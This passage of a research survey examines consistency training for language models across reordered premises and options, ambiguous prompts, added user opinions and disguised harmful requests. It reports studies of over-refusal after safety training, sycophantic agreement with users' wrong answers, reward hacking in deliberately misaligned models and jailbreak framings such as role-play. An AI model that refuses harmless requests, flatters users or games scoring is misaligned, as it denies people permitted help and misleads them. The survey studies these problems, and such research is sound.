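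If the hypothesis is right, training could correct the output stage without changing the judgment. But a designer must first decide which ratings count as "Yes". If only 4 and 5 do, the rating of 3 and the "No" for the boy at the lake already agree, so a penalty for inconsistency would not correct them, even though both are wrong because the sentences describe the same scene.

### The order of independent premises

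"If A then B", "if B then C" and "A is true" imply C in any order. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, used longer problems of this kind to test whether order affects models anyway. A model had to write out a proof, and it scored only if every step was valid. The forward order lists the rules as the proof uses them, and the backward order reverses that list. With 12 rules and no irrelevant ones, the share of correct proofs was:

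| Model | Forward | Partly or fully shuffled | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 76.0–84.5% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 59.5–74.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 0.5–2.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0–0.5% | 0.5% |

The premises do not depend on one another, so all these orders belong in one equivalence set. Models often used the rules in the order given and invented a fact when the next rule did not yet apply.

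Newer results suggest a smaller problem, but they measure something slightly different. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave models shuffled statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked about the two people at the ends of the line. Reshuffling the statements changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. This test compares one random order with another, whereas the largest gaps in Chen and colleagues' table are between the forward order and the rest. Models can also answer the question from a single statement about a person at either end.

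Rewriting the statements lowered scores more than reordering them did. Changing "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy" throughout lowered GPT-4.1's score by another 9.1 points and that of GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, by another 11.2. More reasoning removed most of the sensitivity. When Jiang and Zhai rewrote some statements and reshuffled all of them, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both versions 79% of the time without reasoning and 99% of the time with high effort. In a separate test with 2,048 names, accuracy with high effort still differed between versions, at 94% on one and 65% on the other.

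Order still affects reasoning models on harder puzzles. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) reports significant order effects for every type of puzzle it tests, and for one type shuffling improved performance. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds that many models, like people, commit fewer fallacies when the premises are reversed. The original order is therefore not always the best source of a training target.

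A model can give the same answer to every ordering of a prompt while processing the orderings differently. In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) gave 16 small models shuffled lists of rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2 and asked for G(F(3)). The more accurate models tended to have internal states that distinguished the orders more clearly, with rank correlations between 0.62 and 0.86. The link weakened on the hardest problems once Tao accounted for model size, and a correlation cannot show that tracking the order helps. Still, the result is a reason for caution about training methods that force hidden states to match across orders, because a model may need to track where each rule is to use it.

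### Order that informs

Chen and colleagues also reordered the sentences in 220 school math problems. They excluded problems whose answer would change under any reordering, such as those that describe a series of events in causal order. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0% for GPT-4-turbo and from 67.3% to 51.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Random reordering would probably have lowered accuracy less, because the researchers searched for orders that made a model fail and used those that left the correct answer unchanged.

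One of their examples is close to the limit of what counts as equivalent. Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills and loses ten bills on the way home. At home he spends half of the remaining bills, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills, ending up with 240 of them. The reordered version mentions the lost bills last, after the change into $5 bills. All four models failed on it, and one subtracted ten $5 bills at the end to get 290.

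The phrase "while getting home" still means that the loss came before the spending, so 240 remains the better answer. But as with the restarted router, the order in which events are told suggests the order in which they happened, and a hurried reader might picture a second trip home. Among the problems that GPT-4-turbo solved only in the original order, 45% of the errors came from ignoring the order of events. Some of the measured drop may therefore come from a reasonable expectation that stories tell events in order.

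The order of items in a list or steps in an instruction can also carry information. "I care about price, battery life and weight" may be a ranking, and a laptop recommendation could change if the list were reversed. A shopping list has no such ranking. Swapping the steps in "Rename the file, then upload it" would leave the file on the server with its old name.

Even the order of steps may not matter for some uses. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffles the lines of a model's written reasoning and asks a model to extract the final answer. Accuracy hardly changes, so the orders are nearly interchangeable for that task, though not for checking whether each step follows from the last.

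Later instructions often revise earlier ones. A user who writes "Write the letter in French. Actually, English would be better" wants English, and swapping the sentences makes the request confusing. Two instructions without a word like "actually" can usually change places if one response can satisfy both, as in "Use short sentences. Include the dates." If two instructions conflict, people generally mean the later one.

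Moving text between messages can change its authority. Most chat systems separate a system message, where the developer gives instructions, from the user's messages. "Do not give refunds over $50" is company policy in the system message, and a user should not be able to cancel it. The same sentence from a user might be a joke, a test or a quotation. The two prompts should therefore count as equivalent only if the response should be the same whoever is speaking.

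### Option order and the output map

The order of answer options in a multiple-choice question is usually arbitrary, yet it has had large effects on models' accuracy. *Bits or permutations* (2026) reports that Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75% when they reordered options, and that they suspected the effect arises when a model is unsure between its top choices. The option letters may matter more than the positions. *GYROval* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about which options models favor, and that telling a model the order is random does not remove the bias.

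Stronger models are much less sensitive to option order. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports no significant change in accuracy from shuffling the answer options on law school admission tests. Shuffling changed the results of leading models, among them GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on 0.5% to 6.2% of the questions, compared with 25% to 30% for small models. The small models' gains and losses roughly canceled out, so average accuracy would have hidden this instability. The pattern suggests random answering more than a preference for a position.

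*Bits or permutations* gives a formula that separates the flip rate from the positional skew. The flip rate is the share of questions where the chosen option changes with the order. The skew is the gap between the most and least chosen letters on those questions. If every option appears equally often in every position, the gap across all questions is the flip rate times the skew. A flip rate of 30% and a skew of 20 points give an overall gap of only 6 points, so a model with nearly even letter counts can still change its answers when the options are reordered.

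Training a model to ignore option order requires an output map, a rule saying how the response should change when the prompt changes in a known way. When the options move, the chosen letter should move with them while the chosen content stays the same. Let $t$ be a shuffle that moves the option at position $i$ to position $t(i)$, and let $t(x)$ be the shuffled prompt. The ideal probabilities then satisfy

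$$p^*\big(t(i)\mid t(x)\big)=p^*\big(i\mid x\big)\quad\text{for every } i .$$

In Pres and colleagues' formula, $S$ would mean "the second letter is what the first letter becomes after the shuffle". Ordinary invariance is the special case where the map leaves the response unchanged. When FormatSpread switches the options from letters to numerals, it does something related by rewriting the instructions to name the new labels. For model judges, a rule that turns ratings of 4 and 5 into "Yes" would be an output map.

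Without the map, training rewards the bias it should remove. Four options have 24 possible orders, and each letter is correct in six of them. A model that always answers "B" incurs no penalty because it gives the same response to all 24, but it is wrong 75% of the time. If the orders are equally common, the earlier bound implies that no model that gives the same letter for every order can do better.

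Reordering the options can make some questions invalid even when the answer key is updated correctly. One example is "Which of these is a prime number?" with the options 9, 11, 15 and "None of the above", where the correct option is 11.

| Options A to D | Letter given by the output map | Does the question still work? |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 11, 15, None of the above | B | Yes |
| 15, 9, 11, None of the above | C | Yes |
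| 9, None of the above, 11, 15 | C | No, because B is now true as well |
| None of the above, 9, 11, 15 | C | No, because nothing is above A |

The question fails whenever "None of the above" comes before 11, which happens in 12 of the 24 orders. In six of those it comes first and refers to nothing. In the other six it is true, because none of the numbers above it are prime. A model that picks it in those cases may be reading it literally, and training toward 11 would penalize that reading.

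A designer can avoid this by keeping "None of the above" last and shuffling only the three numbers, which leaves six orders. Rewording that option as "None of the other options" makes all 24 orders usable. In an option such as "Both A and B", the letters must be updated to match the new positions of the options they name.

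## Variants that settle an ambiguity in the original

A prompt is underspecified if it leaves open which of several tasks the user means, and a rewording can settle the matter without anyone noticing. For example, "Sort these by date" doesn't specify whether the oldest or the newest item comes first. One rewriter may add "oldest first" and another "newest first". Both are fair readings of the original, but they put the list in opposite orders.

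### Why rewriters miss the ambiguity

A person or model rewording a prompt first has to understand it, which usually means settling on one reading. Someone used to bank statements that list the newest transaction first may never think of the other order, and so may add "newest first" to the rewrite, where it looks like a helpful detail. A reviewer who checks only whether the rewrite fits the original will approve it, because newest first is one of the orders the original allows.

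Studies of how people and models respond to ambiguity support this indirectly. According to *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), people in a building task tended to act on a presumed reading of an unclear instruction, such as one about "the previous one", instead of asking. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. When asked whether such a question was ambiguous, most models said yes, often 60% to 80% of the time. When given only the question, they nearly always answered it, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. These were older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model told to paraphrase a question is in a similar position, because nobody has told it to look for a second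 reading.

Rewriters can also add requirements. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrote 74 computer tasks in the words of simulated users. One of these users, a retiree hiring a freelancer, wanted a fixed price confirmed before the agent sent anything. The average completion of nine models, scored against the original instructions, fell from 0.689 to 0.441. Most of the cases that lost points involved real errors, but in 11.2% of them the agent had stopped because the user wanted to review a draft or take the last step personally, and the scoring counted this as a failure. A training method that copies the original's target to every rewrite makes the same mistake.

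### Compatible prompts that contradict each other

Two prompts are compatible if at least one task fits both. The bare sorting request is compatible with each rewrite, but the rewrites are not compatible with each other. Compatibility is therefore not transitive, so, like a similarity threshold, it cannot divide prompts into equivalence sets.

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) defines precisely how a vague question relates to its specific versions. Let $W(x)$ be the set of right answers to question $x$. A clarification of $x$ has exactly one right answer, which must be in $W(x)$. Two clarifications are equivalent if they have the same answer. For "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", $W(x)$ contains Sterling Holloway (1967 film) and Scarlett Johansson (2016 film). Tang and colleagues prove that if every answer in $W(x)$ has at least one clarification, each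 answer matches exactly one class of equivalent clarifications. The snake question therefore has two classes of clarification, and it belongs to neither because it has more than one right answer.

Defining clarifications by their answers alone admits unrelated questions. Holloway also voiced Winnie the Pooh, so "Who voiced Winnie the Pooh in 1966?" would count as a clarification of the question about the snake. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and avoid it in practice by writing each clarification from both the question and the answer. A designer who groups prompts only by matching answers could treat such unrelated questions as equivalent.

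### What a shared target does to each prompt

Suppose 70% of the people who send the bare sorting request want the oldest item first and 30% want the newest first. A good model follows the explicit requests and, if it has to guess, sorts the bare request with the oldest first. The table compares this model with two ways of training a model to respond identically to all three prompts. One uses "oldest first" as the target for every prompt. The other moves the response probabilities for the three prompts toward their average, which gives "oldest first" a probability of 0.57 if the prompts are equally common in training.

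| Prompt | Separate answers | "Oldest first" for all | Average for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort these by date | 70% | 70% | 53% |
| Sort these by date, oldest first | 100% | 100% | 57% |
| Sort these by date, newest first | 100% | 0% | 43% |

*Share of users who get the order they want*

Using "oldest first" as the shared target helps nobody and gives everyone who asks for newest first the opposite order. An overall score can hide this. If 90% of users send the bare request and the rest split evenly between the two explicit ones, the share of satisfied users falls only from 73% to 68%. Averaging is worse, because it makes the model's uncertainty about the bare request apply to the explicit ones too.

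If the rewriter always chooses "oldest first", the set contains no contradiction, so the damage is harder to see. Training then teaches the model to always interpret the bare request as "oldest first". This is still right for 70% of users, but the model no longer mentions the other order. If a second rewriter links the same request to "newest first" elsewhere in the data, the two sets merge and the contradiction returns.

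### Treatments for an ambiguous original

The simplest option is to drop the ambiguous item. This prevents the harm but can remove a lot of data. In Su and Cardie's sample of 1,000 questions from a standard collection, annotators had labeled 575 as ambiguous, with an average of 4.3 specific versions each. The designer also has to find the ambiguous items. Most of the models in that study were worse at recognizing clear questions than ambiguous ones, so filtering with a model could also discard many clear ones.

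Running the prompt is another way to find these variants. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from tasks and had agents attempt each shortened version several times. They called a removal benign if the agents always succeeded, divergent if the outcomes varied, and outcome-critical if the agents always failed. They set aside cases where the agents completed a different but valid task, as when "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users". Of 233 shortened office tasks, only 15 were benign. The researchers had looked for details that mattered, so ordinary rewording should cause fewer problems. The test can also miss an ambiguity. If the full task asks for the oldest first and every agent sorts that way by default, deleting "oldest first" looks benign even though the shortened prompt is ambiguous.

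A designer can instead keep only the rewrites that preserve the ambiguity. "Arrange these by date" does, but "Put these in chronological order" specifies that the earliest item comes first. Each reading should also be about as likely as it was for the original prompt. "Put these in date order" allows both readings, but if 90% of the people who write it want the oldest first, it is not quite task-equivalent to the original.

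A one-way relation from general to specific makes use of the explicit rewrites without treating them as equivalent. Any response that fulfills "Sort these by date, oldest first" also fulfills the bare request, but the reverse does not hold. If the model has to answer at once, its ideal probabilities for the general prompt $x$ are a mixture of those for its specific versions $x_r$:

$$p^*(y\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,p^*(y\mid x_r),$$

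where $P(r\mid x)$ is the probability that someone who sends $x$ means reading $r$. For the sorting request, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. When the weights are unknown, a weaker rule is that the response to the general prompt must match the response to at least one specific version. In Pres and colleagues' formula, $S$ would then compare three responses, and nothing would require the two explicit requests to get the same list.

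A model could satisfy either rule by giving all three prompts the same answer, so the explicit prompts need their own correct targets, and the rule should change only how the model responds to the general prompt. Even then, the one-way relation does not make the model answer different wordings of the general prompt consistently, and training for that consistency requires rewrites that preserve the ambiguity.

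### Training a model to ask or to state its assumption

The target for an ambiguous prompt can also be a question ("Oldest or newest first?") or an answer that states its assumption ("Sorted with the oldest first; I can reverse it"). *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) proposes a third form, which gives several answers and states the interpretation behind each. All rewrites that preserve the ambiguity can share one of these targets. Variants that settle the ambiguity must be excluded from this group, or the model learns to ask users for information they have just given.

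The choice between these targets depends on how much harm a mistake does. If the user loses ten minutes to a wrong guess and one minute to a question, guessing on the sorting request takes three minutes on average, so asking is better. Stating the assumption is better still if a user who wanted the other order can fix it in one minute, because the average loss is then about 20 seconds. But if the request is "Delete the old backups", stating the assumption after the deletion is too late. Pu and colleagues point out that when agents work alone for long periods, each question also interrupts someone and delays the work, and too many questions erode trust.

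Tang and colleagues make the target depend on what the model has learned. Their method has the model propose answers, write a clarified question for each and then answer those questions. It keeps the answers that the model reliably gives again. The model should ask for clarification if the method keeps several answers, answer if it keeps one and abstain if it keeps none. A model that has learned only about the 2016 *Jungle Book* would answer "Scarlett Johansson" without asking. That would mislead a user who meant the 1967 film, unless the model also named the 2016 film. The method is not yet accurate enough to build training sets without supervision. With GPT-5.5, the answers it kept for 1,000 ambiguous questions had an average F1 of 49% against the reference answers, though errors in those references probably lowered the score.

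Recent agents still ask unevenly:

- In *NFTBench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks with digital collectibles, ten of 15 models solved at most 30% of the synthetic tasks that called for clarification. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 11 of all 13 clarification tasks.
- *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) used vague instructions for managing software systems. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs and Claude Haiku in up to 44.5%.
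- Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, made parts of 48 tasks ambiguous or left them out. Agents asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs under three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools) and in 26.6% under a fourth.

These rates are not directly comparable, because some of the tasks need a clarifying question more than others. Within Huang and colleagues' study, the benefit of asking depended on what was missing from the prompt. They estimated that if every agent that asked got a full answer, success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the rules on permitted actions were missing. Agents had little reason to ask about a rule that the prompt did not mention, so training them to ask would probably help less when rules are missing.

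Asking more questions does not necessarily help agents complete ambiguous tasks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that agents made changes before asking in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks, but that some models asked needless questions on up to 17.3% of clear ones. When Li and colleagues forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question, its completion of the rewritten tasks did not improve (0.434 before and 0.421 after). In their main experiment, only 24% of the agents' questions concerned something the user had left out.

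Training can improve an agent's decision about whether to ask a clarifying question. *CLEAT* (2026) trains agents to ask when the benefit outweighs the drawbacks. The trained agent asked on 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask on 84% of vague and clear instructions combined. The combined figure matters more for a training set, because an agent that always asked would score 100% on the vague instructions alone.

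### How much sensitivity comes from underspecified prompts

If a prompt doesn't make the task clear, a model may respond differently to two wordings because it guesses differently about what is being asked. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the sensitivity in earlier studies arises this way. They compared minimal prompts, which give a text with little or no explanation of the task, with instruction prompts, which state the task and the permitted labels. They used ten wordings of each kind for each of seven datasets, three for text classification and four multiple-choice. They tested five models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version.

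On the multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied across wordings by 20% to 30% with minimal prompts and by only 2% to 3% with instruction prompts. Average accuracy rose by just 3%, so the main benefit was consistency. Some of that consistency may have come from the instruction prompts being more alike than the minimal ones, because GPT-4o wrote more from the existing ones when the researchers could not find ten. Adding two worked examples per label gave the most consistent improvement for both kinds of prompt.

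Pecher and colleagues also examined the probabilities that the models gave to the label words. With minimal prompts, Llama-3.1-8B often gave every label a probability between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-31}$, so picking the most likely label meant comparing words that the model would almost never produce. Across prompts, the average label probability correlated with accuracy at 0.757 for this model, which accounts for about 57% of the variation in accuracy. For two other Llama models, the correlations were 0.532 and 0.337, which account for about 28% and 11%, so label probability is a much better sign of a good prompt for some models than for others.

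Their last test used what they call a linear probe, though the classifier was nonlinear. It predicts the right label from a model's internal activity at each layer. For sentiment and news topics, the probe was almost as accurate with minimal prompts as with instruction prompts, so the model had the information but did not express it. On the multiple-choice questions, minimal prompts lowered the probe's accuracy by 10% on average, so for harder tasks the vagueness of the prompt also affected how the model processed the question.

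For classification, these results suggest stating the task and labels before trying to train the sensitivity away. They don't show what happens with open-ended tasks, where nobody can list the permitted answers. The ambiguity also differs, because a minimal prompt leaves it unclear whether the model should classify the text at all, while the sorting request could mean either of two definite tasks.

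In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied the more open-ended tasks of explaining code, planning trips and describing products. For each task they chose 20 plausible requirements, such as reminding travelers about visas, and wrote prompts that stated only some of them. On average, models met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often when the prompt left it out. Still, in 41.1% of cases the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did so more often for requirements about format (70.7%) than for those that apply only under certain conditions (22.9%).

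How often models met a requirement also varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when the requirement was unstated, and large drops after a model update were almost twice as common. One update of GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. A rewrite that adds "mention visa rules" therefore changes the request, even if the current model's answer would have covered them anyway.

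A designer who makes every variant fully explicit may replace ambiguity with a different source of error, because models can miss requirements when a prompt contains many of them. Models met 98.7% of requirements that Yang and colleagues stated one at a time, but with 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama-3.3-70B met 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted, but many that the models missed had no obvious conflict.

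Some sensitivity remains even when the task is clear. On the news dataset, Pecher and colleagues found that every model did worse with instruction prompts than with minimal ones, and in several cases accuracy also varied more across wordings. They conclude that instructions alone do not remove all sensitivity, and note that earlier studies with well-specified prompts also found large effects. Chen and colleagues' logic problems specified the task fully, yet shuffling the premises changed the results. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) lists prompt sensitivity among the limitations that persist across all generations of GPT models, but does not measure it.

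A designer can check how much of a model's sensitivity to prompt variants comes from ambiguity by stating the intended task in every variant and measuring the sensitivity again. If some of the variation disappears, it came from the missing information, and training on a shared target would only have taught the model one guess about the task. Any remaining variation is a better reason for invariance training.

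## Opinions, framings and personal facts added to a request

A prompt can state its task in full and still contain other text. Users mention what they think the answer is, say why they are asking, or give their age, job or gender. Training on clean and wrapped prompts assumes that such additions are irrelevant. In the notation of task equivalence, adding a text $w$ to a request $x$ is harmless in a use $T$ only if

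$$p^*_T(y\mid x,w)=p^*_T(y\mid x)\quad\text{for every response } y .$$

An ideal responder who reads $w$ would then have no reason to answer differently. The same sentence can meet this condition for one request but not another. For example, "I live in Denver" is irrelevant to a question about prime numbers but matters for one about baking bread, because dough rises faster at high altitude.

### Training a model to disregard a user's opinion

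Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated view even when the view is wrong. To reduce it, Irpan and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from three public collections and added a user's preference for a wrong answer, as in "I like answer A, but what do you think?" They first had the model answer the original questions, then trained it for one pass to give the same answers when the preference was added.

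They compared this output-level training with activation-level training, which shrinks the squared distance between the model's internal activity as it reads the wrapped prompt and the original model's activity as it reads the clean one. Matching the activity at every position made training unstable, so they matched it only over the ending that both prompts share.

An experiment without any training suggested that activation-level training could work. Irpan and colleagues ran a small model, Gemma 2 2B, on a wrapped prompt and replaced its activations with those recorded from the clean prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Replacing activations at a single layer raised the rate to only 65%.

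The table gives the results of actual training, on questions from a different collection.

| Model | Avoided the user's wrong answer: untrained | Output-level | Activation-level | Accuracy on clean questions: untrained | Output-level | Activation-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
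| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

Both methods improved the Gemma models by 10 to 15 points with little or no loss of accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger model, already resisted most suggestions and gained at most 3 points. It was important to use the model's own answers as targets, since Gemini's accuracy on clean questions fell to 66.4% when Irpan and colleagues trained it on answers written by the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

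The assumption that the user's opinion is irrelevant is sound for the choice of letter in these pairs, because the questions have settled answers and a user's liking for answer A is no reason to think A is right.

### Harmful requests in disguise

Irpan and colleagues applied the same methods to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to fulfill a request it would normally refuse. Each clean prompt was a harmful request, and its wrapped version hid that request in role-play, in a long list of harmless requests, or behind added text. They kept a pair only if the model refused the clean prompt and answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs per model. This filter ensures that every target is a refusal, so the model is never trained to give an unsafe answer.

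The filter does not distinguish framings that got the model to comply by disguising the same request from framings that changed the request. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to commit a burglary but write a burglary scene for a novel, with no usable detail. That pair also passes the filter, and training on it would teach the model to refuse the scene.

Output-level training nearly eliminated successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash in one test, but it also made the model refuse many more harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

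| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Untrained | Output-level | Activation-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, ClearHarm | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Successful attacks, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Harmless lookalikes answered, XSTest | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Harmless lookalikes answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Averaged over the two tests of harmless requests, the share the model answered fell from 93.8% to 75.5%, so it refused about four times as many as before. These tests are small (86 and 105 prompts). Their prompts were designed to resemble harmful ones, so the loss on everyday requests would be smaller.

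Over-refusal, or refusing a harmless request, is a sign that the model treats the request as equivalent to a harmful one. The training set may include prompts it shouldn't, like the burglary scene. Or the set may be sound and the model may have generalized too far, for example by refusing anything that involves role-play. People could find out which by reading the wrapped training prompts and marking those that deserve an answer. If they mark many, the set needs correcting. Otherwise, the designer can add harmless lookalikes with proper answers, which Irpan and colleagues left out to compare the methods in isolation.

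The loss also varied between models. For Gemma 3 27B, output-level training cut the attack success rate on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0%. The share of prompts the model answered stayed at 93.0% on XSTest but fell from 97.1% to 89.4% on WildJailbreak.

Irpan and colleagues warn that their models "might mis-generalize by ignoring too much information". They describe the effect on instruction-following as small, but they also call Gemini's decline on the harmless requests substantial, which better fits the drop of 18 points. The tests recorded only whether the model refused, so a model that answered but overlooked half of what the user had specified would not have scored any lower.

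### What the follow-ups in 2026 change

In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) use the clean prompt to score answers that the model generates during training. The model answers the wrapped prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model, given the clean prompt, scores every token of that answer. Training then discourages tokens to which the copy assigns low probability. In contrast, fine-tuning on fixed answers uses only text that the model generated before training began.

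Han and colleagues tested three models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. After either kind of training, the models chose that answer less often. Han and colleagues also report how much the suggestion raised the chance of choosing it. Subtracting that increase from the rate at which the models chose the wrong answer gives the rate at which they would have chosen it without the suggestion.

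| Average of three models | Untrained | Fine-tuned on clean answers | On-policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the user's wrong answer | 15.4% | 11.2% | 8.1% |
| Would have chosen it without the opinion | 5.7% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Effect of the opinion (points) | 9.7 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

On-policy training therefore removed about three-quarters of the opinion's influence, and most of the remaining 8.1% consists of ordinary errors.

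The method also held up against an attacking model trained separately against each target. The attacker succeeded on at least 94% of the test requests before the targets' on-policy training and on at most 1.2% after it. But the jailbreak training made the models worse at following instructions that a program can check, such as a required length. Qwen3-4B followed every instruction in 84% of prompts before training and 68% after. The share fell from 84% to 76% for Qwen3-8B, which also lost 22 points on a math test, and from 74% to 62% for gpt-oss-20b. Fine-tuning on fixed answers led to much lower shares for two of the three models, 45% for Qwen3-4B and 10% for gpt-oss-20b. These results are more consistent with Irpan and colleagues' warning than with the minimal degradation claimed in the paper's title.

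*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* extends the approach to other kinds of added text, including lists of biographical facts that lead a model to answer as if it were the person described. Output-level training using only facts about Hitler stopped Gemma 3 27B from taking on any of 44 identities, including those of harmless cultural icons. That is a good result if nobody asked for role-play, but not for a history teacher who supplies such facts so that the model will speak as Gandhi.

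Another kind is a series of up to 20 messages rejecting the model's answers, after which Gemma models begin to write as if distressed. Output-level training almost eliminated the distressed tone, while the methods that match internal activity made it worse. Only the tone should stay the same, since the rejections don't justify distress but are evidence that the earlier answers failed. A good reply would try something else or ask what is wrong.

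All these methods rely on the model's clean behavior being sound. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* tests cases where it is not, by applying seven consistency methods to 108 models fine-tuned to misbehave. Training usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. But under every method, sycophancy rose more often than it fell, with reductions in only 12% to 42% of runs. The paper's proposed explanation is that consistency training reinforces any behavior already stable across versions of a prompt. These results do not contradict the improvements in ordinary models, but they mean that a designer has to check the clean answers for the fault the training is meant to remove.

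Penalizing the gap between a model's scores on two versions of a prompt can close the gap by lowering the higher score. To prevent this, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) choose a version whose answer a program can check, such as a multiple-choice question, and train only the open-ended versions toward its score. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, they report a 33% improvement in consistency on unfamiliar prompts. They group prompts that express the same underlying intent. An added opinion or purpose may be part of that intent, or the best evidence of it, so this definition does not settle which additions are irrelevant.

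### When a user's opinion is evidence

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. The user says the answer is B, and users of this kind are right about such questions 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(B\mid\text{user says }B)=\frac{0.4\times 0.8}{0.4\times 0.8+0.6\times 0.2}\approx 0.73 .$$

A model that ignores the user and answers A would be wrong almost three times out of four. If the model had initially given A a probability of 99%, the user's opinion would raise the probability of B only from 1% to about 4%, so ignoring it would do no harm. Ignoring it would also do no harm if such users were right only half the time.

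A stated view therefore matters when the model's answer is uncertain and the user has evidence the model lacks. For example, someone who writes "I think the noise comes from the left rear wheel" has heard the noise. For an exam question that the model can answer reliably, the user's view is close to irrelevant, however confidently they express it.

A model cannot learn this difference from the training data, because Han and colleagues built their pairs so that every opinion supports a wrong answer, including opinions that cite the user's own research or, in the test set, "a leading expert". An opinion is therefore evidence against the answer it names, and a model could do well by distrusting users. The table above suggests that the trained models did not learn to do this, since they still chose the named answer slightly more often than they would have without the opinion. But it does not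 show how they treat a user who is well informed and right. One could test this with questions on which the model is unsure and the user supplies a correct observation.

A user's opinion can affect the rest of a response even when it should not affect the verdict. In one training pair from *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 by the Euclidean algorithm. In the wrapped prompt, the user has divided 56 by 21, got a remainder of 14, and asks whether 14 is the answer. The correct answer is 7 in both cases, but a good reply to the wrapped prompt also explains that 14 is only the first remainder and that the next step is to divide 21 by it. Output-level training toward the clean answer teaches the model to leave the mistake unexplained. The two prompts are equivalent only if the training compares only the final number.

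Whether a stated preference matters also depends on the question. "I like answer A" doesn't help with arithmetic, but a user who says "I like quiet places" when asking for a hotel is stating a requirement. In another pair from the same paper, the user asks whether to leave a small emergency fund in a savings account, and the wrapper adds that they are willing to take significant risks for higher returns. Because the money is for emergencies, the sensible advice may be the same with or without this addition, though a good response would explain why the user's risk tolerance doesn't change it. If the question were about spare money, a financial adviser would need to know the user's risk tolerance.

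Some important additions need not change the response. Han and colleagues also trained models to volunteer safety warnings. In one example, a parent asked for a cherry-tomato snack for a 20-month-old. The frozen copy saw this request along with the fact that children under two should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes, while the model in training saw only the request. The response to either prompt should include the warning, because the fact is true whether or not the prompt includes it. A well-informed model already knows such general facts, but it cannot know facts about a user's life unless the user mentions them.

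### When a stated purpose changes what is appropriate

A user's stated purpose can determine which response would help. "Summarize this contract" calls for a different summary if the user adds "so I can decide whether to sign it" than if they add "for a class on legal writing". Nobody has a motive to lie about such a purpose, and a false claim would do little harm, so a model should take the purpose into account.

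The stated purpose of a dangerous request is also evidence about the person asking. Suppose 80% of honest users mention a legitimate purpose and only 20% of dishonest ones do. Mentioning one then multiplies the odds that the user is honest by four. But if models begin to answer on that basis, dishonest users will learn to make the same claim, and once both groups make it equally often, it will no longer be evidence of honesty.

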